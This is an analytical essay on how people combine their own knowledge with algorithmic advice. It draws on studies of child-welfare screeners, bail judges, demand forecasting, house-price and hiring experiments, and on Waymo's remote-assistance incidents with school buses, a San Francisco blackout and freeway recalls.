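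Suppose two calls both show a low score, but one should have shown a high score. A screener who relies only on the score will treat them alike. If screeners order an investigation more often for the call whose score should have been high, they must be using other information. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. Holstein and colleagues add that screeners were especially likely to avoid errors of omission, in which a low score leads a screener to ignore a call that needed an investigation.

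When the tool miscalculated a family's history, the screeners could still look up the correct history in the county's data system. They may therefore have corrected the score using those records, what the caller told them, or both. They apparently didn't know the tool was faulty, since De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that more information might have allowed the screeners to detect the fault. It seems that people can sometimes make up for a gap in a model's data without knowing about it, provided they form their own view of the case.

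This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the screeners' decisions were right. In the study, departing from a wrong score counts as a success, and a score is wrong if it differs from the one the tool should have displayed, regardless of what happened to the child. Nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families they never visited. A badly wrong score may also be easy to doubt, for example if it is very low for a family with a long history of reports. Screeners might do much worse with a score that is slightly off, or with a correctly calculated one that omits an important fact.

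According to Holstein and colleagues, interviews by Anna Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners were unsure what information the model had and wanted the tool to help them see how that information fitted with their other sources. An unsure screener may count last year's investigation twice by adding it to a score that probably reflects it already, or may leave out a bruise the caller saw that morning because they wrongly assume the score includes it. A later section covers Holstein and colleagues' test of whether prompts about missing features help.

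### Why judges and screeners may differ

The most obvious difference between the screeners and the bail judges is the quality of their extra information. A hotline call is about a particular child and a recent event, and the screener can ask follow-up questions. The judges mostly had a few lines in a report. Some of those details were useful, but others, such as a missing telephone number, mainly misled them.

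Judges and screeners both get poor feedback on their decisions. A judge never finds out whether a detained defendant would have behaved well, and a screener never finds out what an investigator would have seen in a family that got no visit. Bail judges also rotate, so the judge who hears about a violent new arrest is usually not the one who released the defendant. That judge is vividly reminded that releases can go wrong but learns nothing about their own. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which of the defendants they released went on to commit misconduct. This might reduce mistaken releases, but it would not reduce mistaken detentions and could encourage them.

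Workload may matter too. Hearings of under five minutes, in a court that runs day and night, leave little time to work out what an unusual fact implies. None of these studies measured workload, so they can't show how much of the difference it explains.

Overrides also reflect the rules and incentives around them. The bail judges could override for any reason, while a pretrial officer needed a supervisor's approval to recommend an override. Nearly all of the officers' recommended overrides were towards detention. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges bear less of the blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended it. If so, some judges may override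 towards detention, or agree with the algorithm, to avoid blame.

The two studies may differ most in what they count as success. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that was working normally, while De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at what screeners did when the tool was broken. The same people could do badly on the first test and well on the second. Suppose that in a hypothetical agency, overrides cause two extra mistakes per 100 cases when the score is right and prevent 18 per 100 when it is wrong. Discretion then prevents more mistakes than it causes only if the score is wrong in more than 10% of cases. Neither study measured both figures, so the Allegheny screeners' success and the bail judges' failures don't show whether the other group should keep its discretion.

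## Telling people what the model cannot see: three experiments

If screeners at a child-welfare agency are unsure what their risk score reflects, the agency could easily add a line under it saying that the score comes from official records and leaves out the phone call. Screeners who read the line would know what the model lacked, but they might not make better decisions. Three research teams have run relevant experiments, each giving a useful fact to the person and withholding it from the algorithm.

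### Averaging two forecasts

An algorithm forecasts next week's sales of every product for a shop manager. It usually forecasts better than the manager does, but sometimes the manager knows something that isn't in its data, such as a promotion that starts on Monday. The manager should leave most of the forecasts alone and change the ones for the promoted products.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, proposed that people do something simpler, which they call naïve advice weighting. A person makes their own forecast *h*, looks at the algorithm's forecast *a*, and gives an answer somewhere between them:

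$$\hat{y} = w\,h + (1-w)\,a$$

The weight *w* is the share the person gives to their own forecast. The method is naïve because *w* is the same for every product, whether or not the person knows anything extra.

In this invented example, the manager always splits the difference, so *w* is 0.5:

| | Ordinary product | Promoted product |
|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 100 | 200 |
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
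| Manager's own forecast | 120 | 190 |
| Manager's answer | 110 | 145 |
| Error | 10 | 55 |

The manager had nothing to add on the ordinary product and erred by giving their own forecast too much weight, which is automation neglect. On the promoted product, their forecast was nearly right, and they showed automation bias by following the algorithm too much. The same habit produced both errors, and a researcher who measured only the average weight the manager gave the algorithm could miss both.

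A different constant weight would not solve the problem. If one product in 20 is on promotion and the other 19 are like the ordinary one, splitting the difference gives an average error of 12.25 units. The best constant weight on the manager's forecast is zero, which means always copying the algorithm. This gives an average error of 5 units, all from the promoted product. A manager who copies the algorithm for the 19 ordinary products and uses their own forecast for the promoted one has an average error of 0.5 units.

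In Balakrishnan and colleagues' first experiment, online participants could see an algorithm's predictions as they forecast demand for 20 products. Their answers showed the expected bias towards a constant weight, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

### Showing people the inputs

In the second experiment, the team told participants which features (input data) the algorithm used, but not how it turned them into a forecast. Participants became better at judging when and how to depart from the algorithm's forecast, and their prediction error fell by 25%. This result is practical because a company can publish a list of inputs even for a model too complicated for anyone to explain.

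The 25% reduction cannot be compared directly with the 20% to 61% increase because the percentages have different bases. A 20% increase is reversed by a 17% cut, and a 61% increase by a 38% cut. If participants in both experiments began with about the same bias, disclosure would have removed all of the increase at the low end of the range and roughly two-thirds of it at the high end.

A third experiment tried to stop people averaging altogether. The intervention encouraged them to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, and error fell by 34%. Some algebra shows why this might work. Let sales be the sum of ordinary demand and the effect of a promotion. The manager's own forecast is then an estimate of ordinary demand, $\hat{f}$, plus an estimate of the promotion's effect, $\hat{g}$. Averaging it with the algorithm's forecast gives:

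$$w(\hat{f}+\hat{g})+(1-w)\,a=\big[w\hat{f}+(1-w)\,a\big]+w\hat{g}$$

The bracketed term is a worse estimate of ordinary demand than the algorithm's alone, because it includes some of the manager's errors. The last term includes only a fraction *w* of the promotion, the one thing the manager knew better. Starting from *a* and adding all of $\hat{g}$ avoids both problems.

Even that rule can overshoot. Imagine a shop that runs promotions in half of all December weeks, each worth 100 extra sales. An algorithm that knows the month but not the promotion schedule will have learned that December sales are higher, and its December forecasts will already include 50 of the 100. A manager who knows that a promotion is on should add 50, and one who knows that there isn't one should subtract 50. In general, if *X* is the algorithm's data and *Z* the missing fact, the right adjustment is

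$$g(Z)-\mathbb{E}[g(Z)\mid X]$$

which is the effect of the fact minus the part that the algorithm has already picked up from related data. A list of inputs tells the manager that the promotion schedule is missing, but not that half of its effect is already in the forecast.

Radiologists who counted the same shadow twice made a related mistake. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains that informative AI advice can do harm because people misjudge how much it overlaps with what they already know.

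### Reminders about house prices

Holstein and colleagues tested a more insistent kind of disclosure. They asked 664 American adults to predict the sale prices of houses. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a price predicted by a model trained on sales in Ames, Iowa. The researchers had withheld three of the facts from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the house's materials and finish. The model's accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 80.6% for a version that had all eight facts. The team balanced the sample so that the missing facts would raise the predicted price for half the houses and lower it for the other half, which prevented participants from doing well just by always guessing a bit above the model.

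Everyone priced 12 houses for practice and learned the true price after each one. They then priced 12 more without feedback. The experiment had three conditions:

- **No prompts.** Participants got no information about what the model lacked.
- **Initial prompt.** A message before the practice houses named the three missing facts.
- **Initial and real-time prompts.** Participants got the same message at the start and again next to every house, with the three facts highlighted in yellow.

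The reminders changed how people combined their information. Holstein and colleagues tried to reconstruct participants' answers from only the model's prediction and the three missing facts. The squared error of this reconstruction in the group with reminders was just over half that in the other groups. The difference came entirely from people who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale, about a quarter of the sample. Without constant reminders, many of them had little trust in the model and worked out prices from the homes' features, including those the model already had. One, who had seen only the initial prompt, said the model was no help and gave the missing facts as a reason.

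Experienced participants who got reminders relied more on combining the model's prediction with the missing facts. One assumed that the model had used an average value for any missing fact, and adjusted the predicted price up or down accordingly. This is close to the rule for the December promotions. More precisely, the model's prediction reflects the average for similar houses. A house built in 2004 probably has a better finish than one built in 1950, so a model that includes the year of construction already partly accounts for the difference in finish.

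Less experienced participants also responded to the reminders, by giving more weight to the rating of materials and finish, the most informative of the three facts.

### Better mixing without better predictions

None of this produced a significant improvement in accuracy. In every group, participants came closer to the true price than the model did:

| Condition | How much closer than the model, on average |
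|---|---|
| No prompts | $17,466 |
| Initial prompt | $15,560 |
| Initial and real-time prompts | $20,226 |

People who had heard nothing about the gap therefore still made good use of the missing facts, most likely because they had learned to do so from the practice houses. If the true price is repeatedly above the model's prediction when the finish is good, a participant can learn to adjust for the finish without knowing why the adjustment works. One person in the group with no prompts said they went above the model's price when the ratings were over 6 and below it otherwise. Across the three groups, 80% of participants mentioned at least one of the missing facts when they explained their method.

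The group with reminders did about $2,760 better than the group without prompts, but the difference was not significant. The margin of error runs from a slight loss to a benefit about twice that size, so the result also doesn't show that reminders are useless.

Among less experienced participants, the initial prompt alone made predictions worse. Holstein and colleagues suspect that it made people distrust the model in general without helping them correct it. Reminders of the specific facts next to each house seem to have prevented this, perhaps because they limited people's doubts to those facts. The explanation is sensible, but the evidence that the prompt did harm is weak. The effect only just reaches statistical significance. The analysis also adjusts for differences between houses but treats each person's 12 predictions as if they came from 12 people, which usually makes results look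 more certain than they are.

Disclosing that a model lacks a feature can mislead people if the model already has most of the same information. The type of heating is one of the best single predictors of a house's price, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8%, because related features already contained most of the information. During practice, prompts led less experienced people to try using it. They had stopped by the test, presumably because feedback had shown them that it didn't help. Without feedback, they might have kept adjusting for it and counted the same information twice.

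The researchers had data on the heating, so they could measure how redundant it was. Most missing context can't be checked this way because there is no data on it. If a hotline's records have never included the tone of a caller's voice, no analyst can measure how much of the tone's predictive value the existing score already captures, so a designer who writes a prompt about tone is guessing that it adds something.

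Participants in this experiment also got the missing facts as neat values in a table, whereas missing context is often much vaguer. In earlier classroom studies, Kenneth Holstein and others watched teachers check an AI system's recommendations against students' body language and what students told them. The teachers sometimes reinterpreted a recommendation or decided it didn't apply. A prompt can remind a teacher to think about such things, but asking the teacher to write them down may backfire. Holstein and colleagues cite research in which people who had to state their criteria drifted towards ones that were easier to put into words but less reliable.

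### A hiring task in which everyone knew

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) told all their participants about the missing fact, then studied whether showing them the AI's reasoning might weaken that fact's influence. Many AI products now show users a version of the reasoning that led to an answer. Reading it might help users catch mistakes, or it might persuade them to accept the answer.

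The 752 participants acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had a score from 1 to 5 for education and another for experience. In the second half of the experiment, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which stood for what a manager learns by meeting someone. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never received this score. The researchers generated the correct decisions from a formula of the following kind, where *c* is a constant:

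$$\log\frac{P(\text{hire})}{1-P(\text{hire})}=c+1.0\,(\text{education})+1.2\,(\text{experience})+1.5\,(\text{fit})$$

Personality fit has the largest coefficient, so it can reverse a decision. A candidate with a 50% chance of being a correct hire at a fit of 3 would have a 95% chance at a fit of 5 and a 5% chance at a fit of 1.

Participants and the AI learned from the same ten past hiring decisions. The researchers had set the coefficients so that the AI would be more accurate than people who lacked the personality score and less accurate than people who had it. Participants judged 20 candidates without the personality score and 20 with it. For each candidate, they made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. Each correct decision, initial or final, earned $0.075.

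One group saw only a spinning icon and a message that the AI was thinking. A second group saw a brief argument for the recommendation, and a third saw a longer version with three separate arguments.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without the personality score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with the personality score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
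| Gain in accuracy from the personality score | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

All three groups made much better decisions and agreed with the AI less once they had the personality score. But both changes were smaller among people who saw the reasoning. The length of the reasoning did not significantly affect how often people agreed with the AI.

### What the design rules out

The difference between the groups can't be explained by participants not knowing that the AI lacked the personality score. They were told this in the instructions before the second half. They also repeated their training on the ten past decisions, this time with the personality scores included.

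Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, is also an unlikely explanation. Participants had to commit to their own decision, with money at stake, before they saw the AI's recommendation, so it could not have shaped their first impression of a candidate, and they could not save effort by waiting for it. Chen and colleagues also showed the spinning icon for as long as the brief reasoning took to appear, so that a longer wait would not explain the difference between those two groups.

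People made a decision using a personality score they knew the AI lacked, read the AI's argument, and then sometimes deferred to the AI. By design, people given the score were more accurate than the AI, so deferring would usually have been a mistake.

The title's "crowds out" is rather strong for an effect of this size. Compared with the group that saw no reasoning, brief reasoning reduced the gain by about a ninth and extensive reasoning by a little over a sixth. Some of that reduction may not reflect worse use of the personality score. The gain is the difference between the two halves of the experiment, and Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was a good idea, which left less room for improvement. The agreement figures are easier to interpret. When the personality score was shown, people who saw reasoning agreed with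 the AI about four percentage points more often than people who did not.

A similar loss occurred among radiologists, who engaged less with a patient's history when an AI prediction was on the screen.

### How a sound argument can mislead

In one example, a candidate scored 1 for education and 3 for experience. The AI's explanation was that the company had once rejected someone with the same experience and a much better education, so it could hardly hire this candidate. That argument is reasonable based on education and experience alone.

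The past decisions look odd, though, to anyone who considers only education and experience. The company had hired a candidate who scored 4 for education and 2 for experience, and had rejected one who scored 4 for both. Personality fit would be a natural explanation, although chance also played a part because the formula gives only probabilities. The rejected candidate in the AI's argument may also have been rejected for poor personality fit, which would make that case a poor guide to the new candidate. Participants had seen the personality scores for these past cases and could have worked this out, but the argument mentioned only education and experience, so they had to remember for themselves that personality was missing.

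Chen and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the original reasoning more tidily before participants read it. For the extensive version, they told it to give three reasons that supported the final decision. For the brief version, they told it to state a clear decision and avoid endings such as "difficult to decide". Commercial products also shorten their models' reasoning, so the test is realistic in that respect. But the arguments were one-sided, and text that kept the model's doubts might have had a different effect.

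Some evidence suggests that it would. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied the format, correctness and expressed certainty of an AI's rationales. Format made no significant difference. Correct rationales and expressions of certainty made people trust the AI more and adopt its advice more often, while expressions of uncertainty had the opposite effect. A statement such as "this recommendation does not take personality into account" might therefore work better inside the reasoning than in the instructions, though none of these studies tested this.

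A study of medical students suggests that the problem goes beyond hiring. For *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 students. Explanations of the AI's advice raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Explanations therefore help on average if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time, which is a low threshold. A hospital could measure this average benefit even if explanations do harm in the cases where a doctor's extra knowledge matters most. In those cases the AI lacks a decisive fact, so it is more likely to be wrong.

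### Why disclosure helped with forecasts but not clearly with houses

Disclosure reduced error by a quarter in the forecasting study and had no significant effect on accuracy in the house-price study. The hiring experiment shows that people who know what the AI lacks can gain a lot from their own information. But everyone in it knew about the gap, so it can't show how much of the gain came from being told.

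Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict. In the forecasting study, the value of people's private information varied from one prediction to another, and the list of inputs helped them work out which forecasts to leave unchanged. In the house-price study, the same three facts were missing every time, so participants could learn by trial and error a single habit that always worked, such as raising the estimate for a good finish.

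Feedback probably matters as well. Participants in the house-price study learned the true price after each practice house, so the prompts could add little. In the hiring experiment, Chen and colleagues gave no feedback between candidates, to keep the groups from learning at different rates. Judges and screeners who use risk scores also get little feedback. Holstein and colleagues expect prompts to be more useful in such jobs, and also where people have to search through hundreds of items instead of eight. That seems right, but none of these experiments varied the amount of feedback to test it. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Anna Kawakami and colleagues in which feedback and extra information about an AI together made people better at recognizing its mistakes, but that study doesn't separate the effects of the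 two.

The effect of expertise is harder to compare across the experiments. In the house-price study, people with more experience of browsing homes tended to disregard the model unless they were repeatedly reminded of its specific gaps, while a single warning may have misled people with less experience. About 60% of participants in the hiring experiment had some hiring experience, but it can't have helped them much, because an artificial formula determined the right answers. Chen and colleagues think professionals could respond in either direction. A doctor may be more confident in what they know, or may be more easily persuaded by reasoning that uses medical vocabulary. The nearest evidence comes from the medical students, who are not yet experts.

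Knowing an AI's limits may also be of little use to people who can't judge their own. Spitzer and colleagues had 240 people classify others as earning more or less than $50,000 a year, with the option of handing any case to an AI. Some participants saw how incomes were distributed within groups, such as people with a PhD, some saw how accurate the AI was for each group, and some saw both. Only those who saw both did significantly better. People kept more cases when they saw the income information and handed over more when they saw the AI's accuracy. The study was about delegation, not missing facts, but a manager with a promotion schedule similarly has to judge where the algorithm is weak and whether their own estimate is any better.

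Chen and colleagues suggest letting the person interrupt the AI's reasoning to ask whether it has considered a particular fact, or having the AI ask for the person's knowledge before it makes a recommendation. With the second approach, the hiring manager's view of a candidate's personality would become part of the recommendation instead of being weighed against it. This would work only if people realized they knew something the AI did not and could express it. In the hiring experiment, participants received the missing fact as a number from 1 to 5, and the instructions told them that the AI lacked it.

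## Robotaxis, remote helpers and a stopped school bus

Driverless taxis can already request a person's knowledge before they act, roughly as Chen and colleagues suggested for hiring software. When a robotaxi's software can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to someone in an office hundreds of miles away. In this arrangement, called remote assistance, the helper gives the vehicle information or advice but does not drive it. The helper is meant to supply missing context, but often has only the car's own cameras as a source.

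### How a car asks for help

Most of the public detail comes from Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches a construction site where the cones form an unusual pattern. The car sends a remote helper a question about which lane the cones close. The helper can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The helper can answer the question, mark a lane as closed, request that the car use a particular lane, or propose a path. The car keeps processing its sensor data while it waits, and its software decides whether to use the answer.

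In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote assistance. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its helpers can only advise, and that a truck should still be able to pull over safely if no one answers its request for help. At May Mobility, helpers suggest driving choices or approve ones the vehicle proposes. Zoox's helpers can see what the vehicle intends to do next. Tesla's can drive the car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026).

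In its reply to Markey, Waymo says its cars send a request to a remote helper when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when the software could proceed with confidence. The car resolves most of these requests itself before a helper answers. Otherwise an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the helper returns to a pool to wait for another car's request. Helpers don't monitor cars between requests, so they start each one with no prior awareness of the car's situation. Waymo measures their performance by correctness and handling time, and withdraws a helper's certification immediately after a mistake.

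A remote helper who answers from the car's video has no second source of information, unlike a radiologist, who has the referring doctor's note as well as the image. Glare or a passing truck that confuses the software may therefore confuse the helper too. The helper mainly adds a human interpretation of the scene.

None of the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often helpers intervene. Waymo also withheld, as confidential, the share of requests in which the helper's answer changes the car's plan and any incidents to which remote assistance contributed. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often helpers are wrong. Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance programme in 2025. The audit found that the programme followed an industry guide to best practice, which is evidence about its procedures but not its error rate.

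### The stop on East Oltorf Street

One wrong answer is public because a school bus in Austin, Texas, had cameras. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, described the event in its preliminary report of 3 March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, the bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, which are signs that swing out from the driver's side, were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no barrier between them. Events then went as follows:

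1. A Waymo car with nobody in it, coming the other way in the left-hand through lane, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The stopped Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus in the right-hand eastbound lane.
5. A helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
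6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and there were no crashes. The NTSB report gives the order of events but not the reason the car sent its question. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the passing vehicles prompted it, which is possible but not stated in the NTSB's text.

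The radiologists and judges in earlier sections were supposed to correct a model when it lacked a fact. In Austin, the car had stopped as the law required, but it set off again after a person gave it incorrect information.

### What would explain the wrong answer

The NTSB has not yet given a cause. To find one, investigators would need to see the video as the helper saw it, with the same sharpness and camera angle. The three westbound cars drove between the Waymo car and the bus, so they may have hidden the stop arms part of the time.

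A slow connection is an unlikely explanation. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres, and the arms were still out when the car passed, so the helper's answer was already wrong when given, even if it arrived several seconds late. Markey's office reasonably asks whether the helper held a US driver's license, but the helper was in Michigan, so the case is not evidence about Waymo's helpers in the Philippines, who hold local licenses.

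It is also unknown how long the helper had to answer, or how long they took. Scoring helpers on how quickly they handle requests could encourage hasty answers, but nothing published shows that haste played a part here.

The question's wording may have mattered, because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could answer either. The NTSB's account doesn't establish whether the helper could answer "I can't tell", or knew that the car might drive on after a "No". A helper who took the question for routine labelling might take less care than one who knew that children were about to cross.

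The traffic could have misled the helper as well. Four cars had passed the bus before the answer came. Cars moving freely past a bus usually suggest that its signals are off, but these drivers were breaking the law.

Investigators would also have to establish why the car acted on the answer. Every company assured Markey's office that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and the office cites Austin as a reason for doubt. The assurance is hard to keep when a car asks because its software can't settle the question alone. In an invented example, the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and helpers answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After one "No", the odds are

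$$\frac{9}{1}\times\frac{0.01}{0.99}=\frac{1}{11}$$

which is a probability of about 8%. Software that went with the likelier answer would drive on. But if passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting, the car should wait unless the probability is below 0.1%. A "No" from a second helper would bring it down to 0.09%, but only if the two helpers' mistakes were independent. Two people looking at the same blocked view could easily make the same mistake, so it would be safer for the car to wait until the arms folded.

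Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expects the full investigation to take 12 to 24 months. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he cautions against guessing the cause before then.

### The recall and the incidents after it

Waymo's trouble with school buses began before January. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, describes a case in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it, past the extended stop arm and near children who were getting off.

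By December, Texas officials had counted at least 19 violations since the start of the school year. Shepardson reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it had fixed the problem, and that Waymo refused. On 10 December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update that it had already finished installing on 17 November. It said a fault contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then proceeding.

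Almost a year later, NHTSA opened a review of whether the update was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, so the update left part of the problem unsolved. This doesn't mean the update made the cars worse, because the period after it was probably longer and Waymo's weekly mileage rose from about two million in October 2025 to four million in February 2026.

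Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Later changes may have helped, but a car is cited only if someone catches the violation. Koopman points out that most of the reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras.

If helpers' answers caused some of the later incidents, better bus detection alone would not prevent them. Waymo would also have to change when the car contacts a helper, which questions it sends, or how much weight the software gives to the reply.

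### One power cut, thousands of dark signals

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. The most useful fact was the extent of the outage, which no single car could observe, whereas the school bus's signals had been in front of the car. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm before they cross.

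Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike", helpers fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion. A Waymo director told city supervisors that the cars had coped at first but the trouble grew towards evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

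Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that officials at a hearing on the outage cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Video shown at the hearing showed fire trucks and city buses stuck behind the cars. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they waited 53 minutes on one call.

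Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one helper for every 43 cars, which may be enough as long as the cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them need it at once.

An invented example shows the effect. Each request takes a helper 30 seconds, so 70 helpers can answer 140 a minute. Normally each of the 3,000 cars asks once every 50 minutes. That makes 60 requests a minute, and helpers are busy less than half the time. Then the power fails around 1,000 of the cars, and each of those would now ask every five minutes. Demand rises to 240 requests a minute, which is far more than the helpers can answer. Cars start to queue, and a car in the queue can't ask anything else, so the average wait *W*, in minutes, settles where requests match capacity:

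$$\frac{1000}{5+W}+\frac{2000}{50+W}=140$$

The wait comes out to about 4.7 minutes. At any moment, nearly half of the 1,000 cars in the blackout are stopped, waiting for an answer. The other 2,000 cars wait just as long for help, even in cities with normal power, because all the cars share one pool of helpers.

The total amount of work can't explain the backlog by itself. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had produced one 30-second request, 70 helpers could have handled the whole day's requests in 50 minutes. The requests must have bunched together, taken much longer than usual, come repeatedly from the same cars, or gone to far fewer than 70 people, but the published figures don't show which.

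Stopped cars can also create work for helpers. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre, some robotaxis blocked others, so someone would have had to free them in the right order. That is difficult if helpers handle each car separately.

The power company, the city and Waymo knew about the blackout, but each helper was answering questions about one dark intersection at a time. Waymo responded by sending every car information about regional power cuts so that it could cross dark intersections more decisively. In the invented example, if that information led the cars in the blackout to ask for help every 20 minutes instead of every five, requests would drop to 90 a minute and the queue would disappear. Waymo would need more than 120 helpers on duty to eliminate the queue by hiring, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day.

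A company can also take cars off the road. Waymo eventually paused its service during the power cut and told its cars to pull over. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Zoox told Markey that it watches how busy its helpers are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. That would limit the queue for help before waiting cars block streets.

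### Floods, closed lanes and police hand signals

Waymo had more warning of the storm that flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026. The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. By then, one car had stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street. Stopping was a cautious response to the water, but it blocked one of the only passable lanes, as Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*.

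Five days later, Waymo acted sooner than it had before. With more storms and exceptionally high tides forecast, it paused its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports. A weather forecast covers the whole city and is available in advance, so the company could act before any car reached deep water and requested help.

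Closed roads are harder because the relevant fact may be local and very recent. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars entered construction zones and another tried to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, an officer turns on the patrol car's lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody overtakes while crews clear the road ahead. No sign warns drivers about it. The first one Hogan encountered was confusing, but Hogan slowed down, assuming that the officer did not want anyone to pass.

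Waymo took its cars off interstate highways nationwide, then filed two recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo said that the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still developing a remedy. It had already recalled thousands of cars over freeway construction zones, after some drove past ramp-closure signs.

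Remote assistance is a weak safeguard against mistakes that the car's software doesn't detect. If the software wrongly classifies a closed lane as open, nothing triggers a request for help, and no helper is watching the car. Similarly, if a coding agent misses the ambiguity in a request, nothing prompts it to ask for clarification.

Hand signals also complicate the remedy for power cuts. During the December blackout, police directed traffic at some dark intersections. Information about a regional power cut would help a car treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that rule is wrong where an officer is holding traffic back. Nothing published links Waymo's December changes to the November recall, but accurate information about a whole city can still make a car's software overconfident at a particular intersection.

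### Crash rates and rules for helpers

Waymo's main reply to its critics is its crash record. It told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The comparison is Waymo's own, but the difference is large and concerns the outcome that matters most.

Cars can have a low crash rate and still behave badly around school buses, because illegally passing a bus rarely causes a crash. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars do this perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Human drivers do it often too, with about 39.3 million illegal passes in a year according to a survey cited in School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Crash statistics also leave out the delay when a stopped car blocks a fire truck.

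The United States has no general federal standard for remote assistance. NHTSA has set training and reporting conditions for Zoox as part of an exemption that allows its vehicles on the road. Zoox also cites a California rule on training helpers. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry and is preparing legislation. The NTSB intends to issue non-binding recommendations.

One dispute is over whether a helper counts as a driver. Waymo says its helpers only advise, since the software can reject what they send. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, objects that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a computer, and that supplying one input can be enough to make someone a driver. The Austin case somewhat supports this argument, because the car did not move until the helper answered. If regulators accepted the argument, helpers abroad might need US licenses.

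Markey's office also favours US licenses for helpers, and objects to placing them overseas because connections would be slower and data would have weaker legal protection. Those rules might be worthwhile, but they would probably not have prevented the wrong answer from Michigan or the queue in San Francisco. Requiring companies to publish helpers' error rates and waiting times would address both problems more directly, because regulators could see whether the questions were clear and enough people were on duty to answer them.

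## The Minab school strike: outdated records and hurried human review

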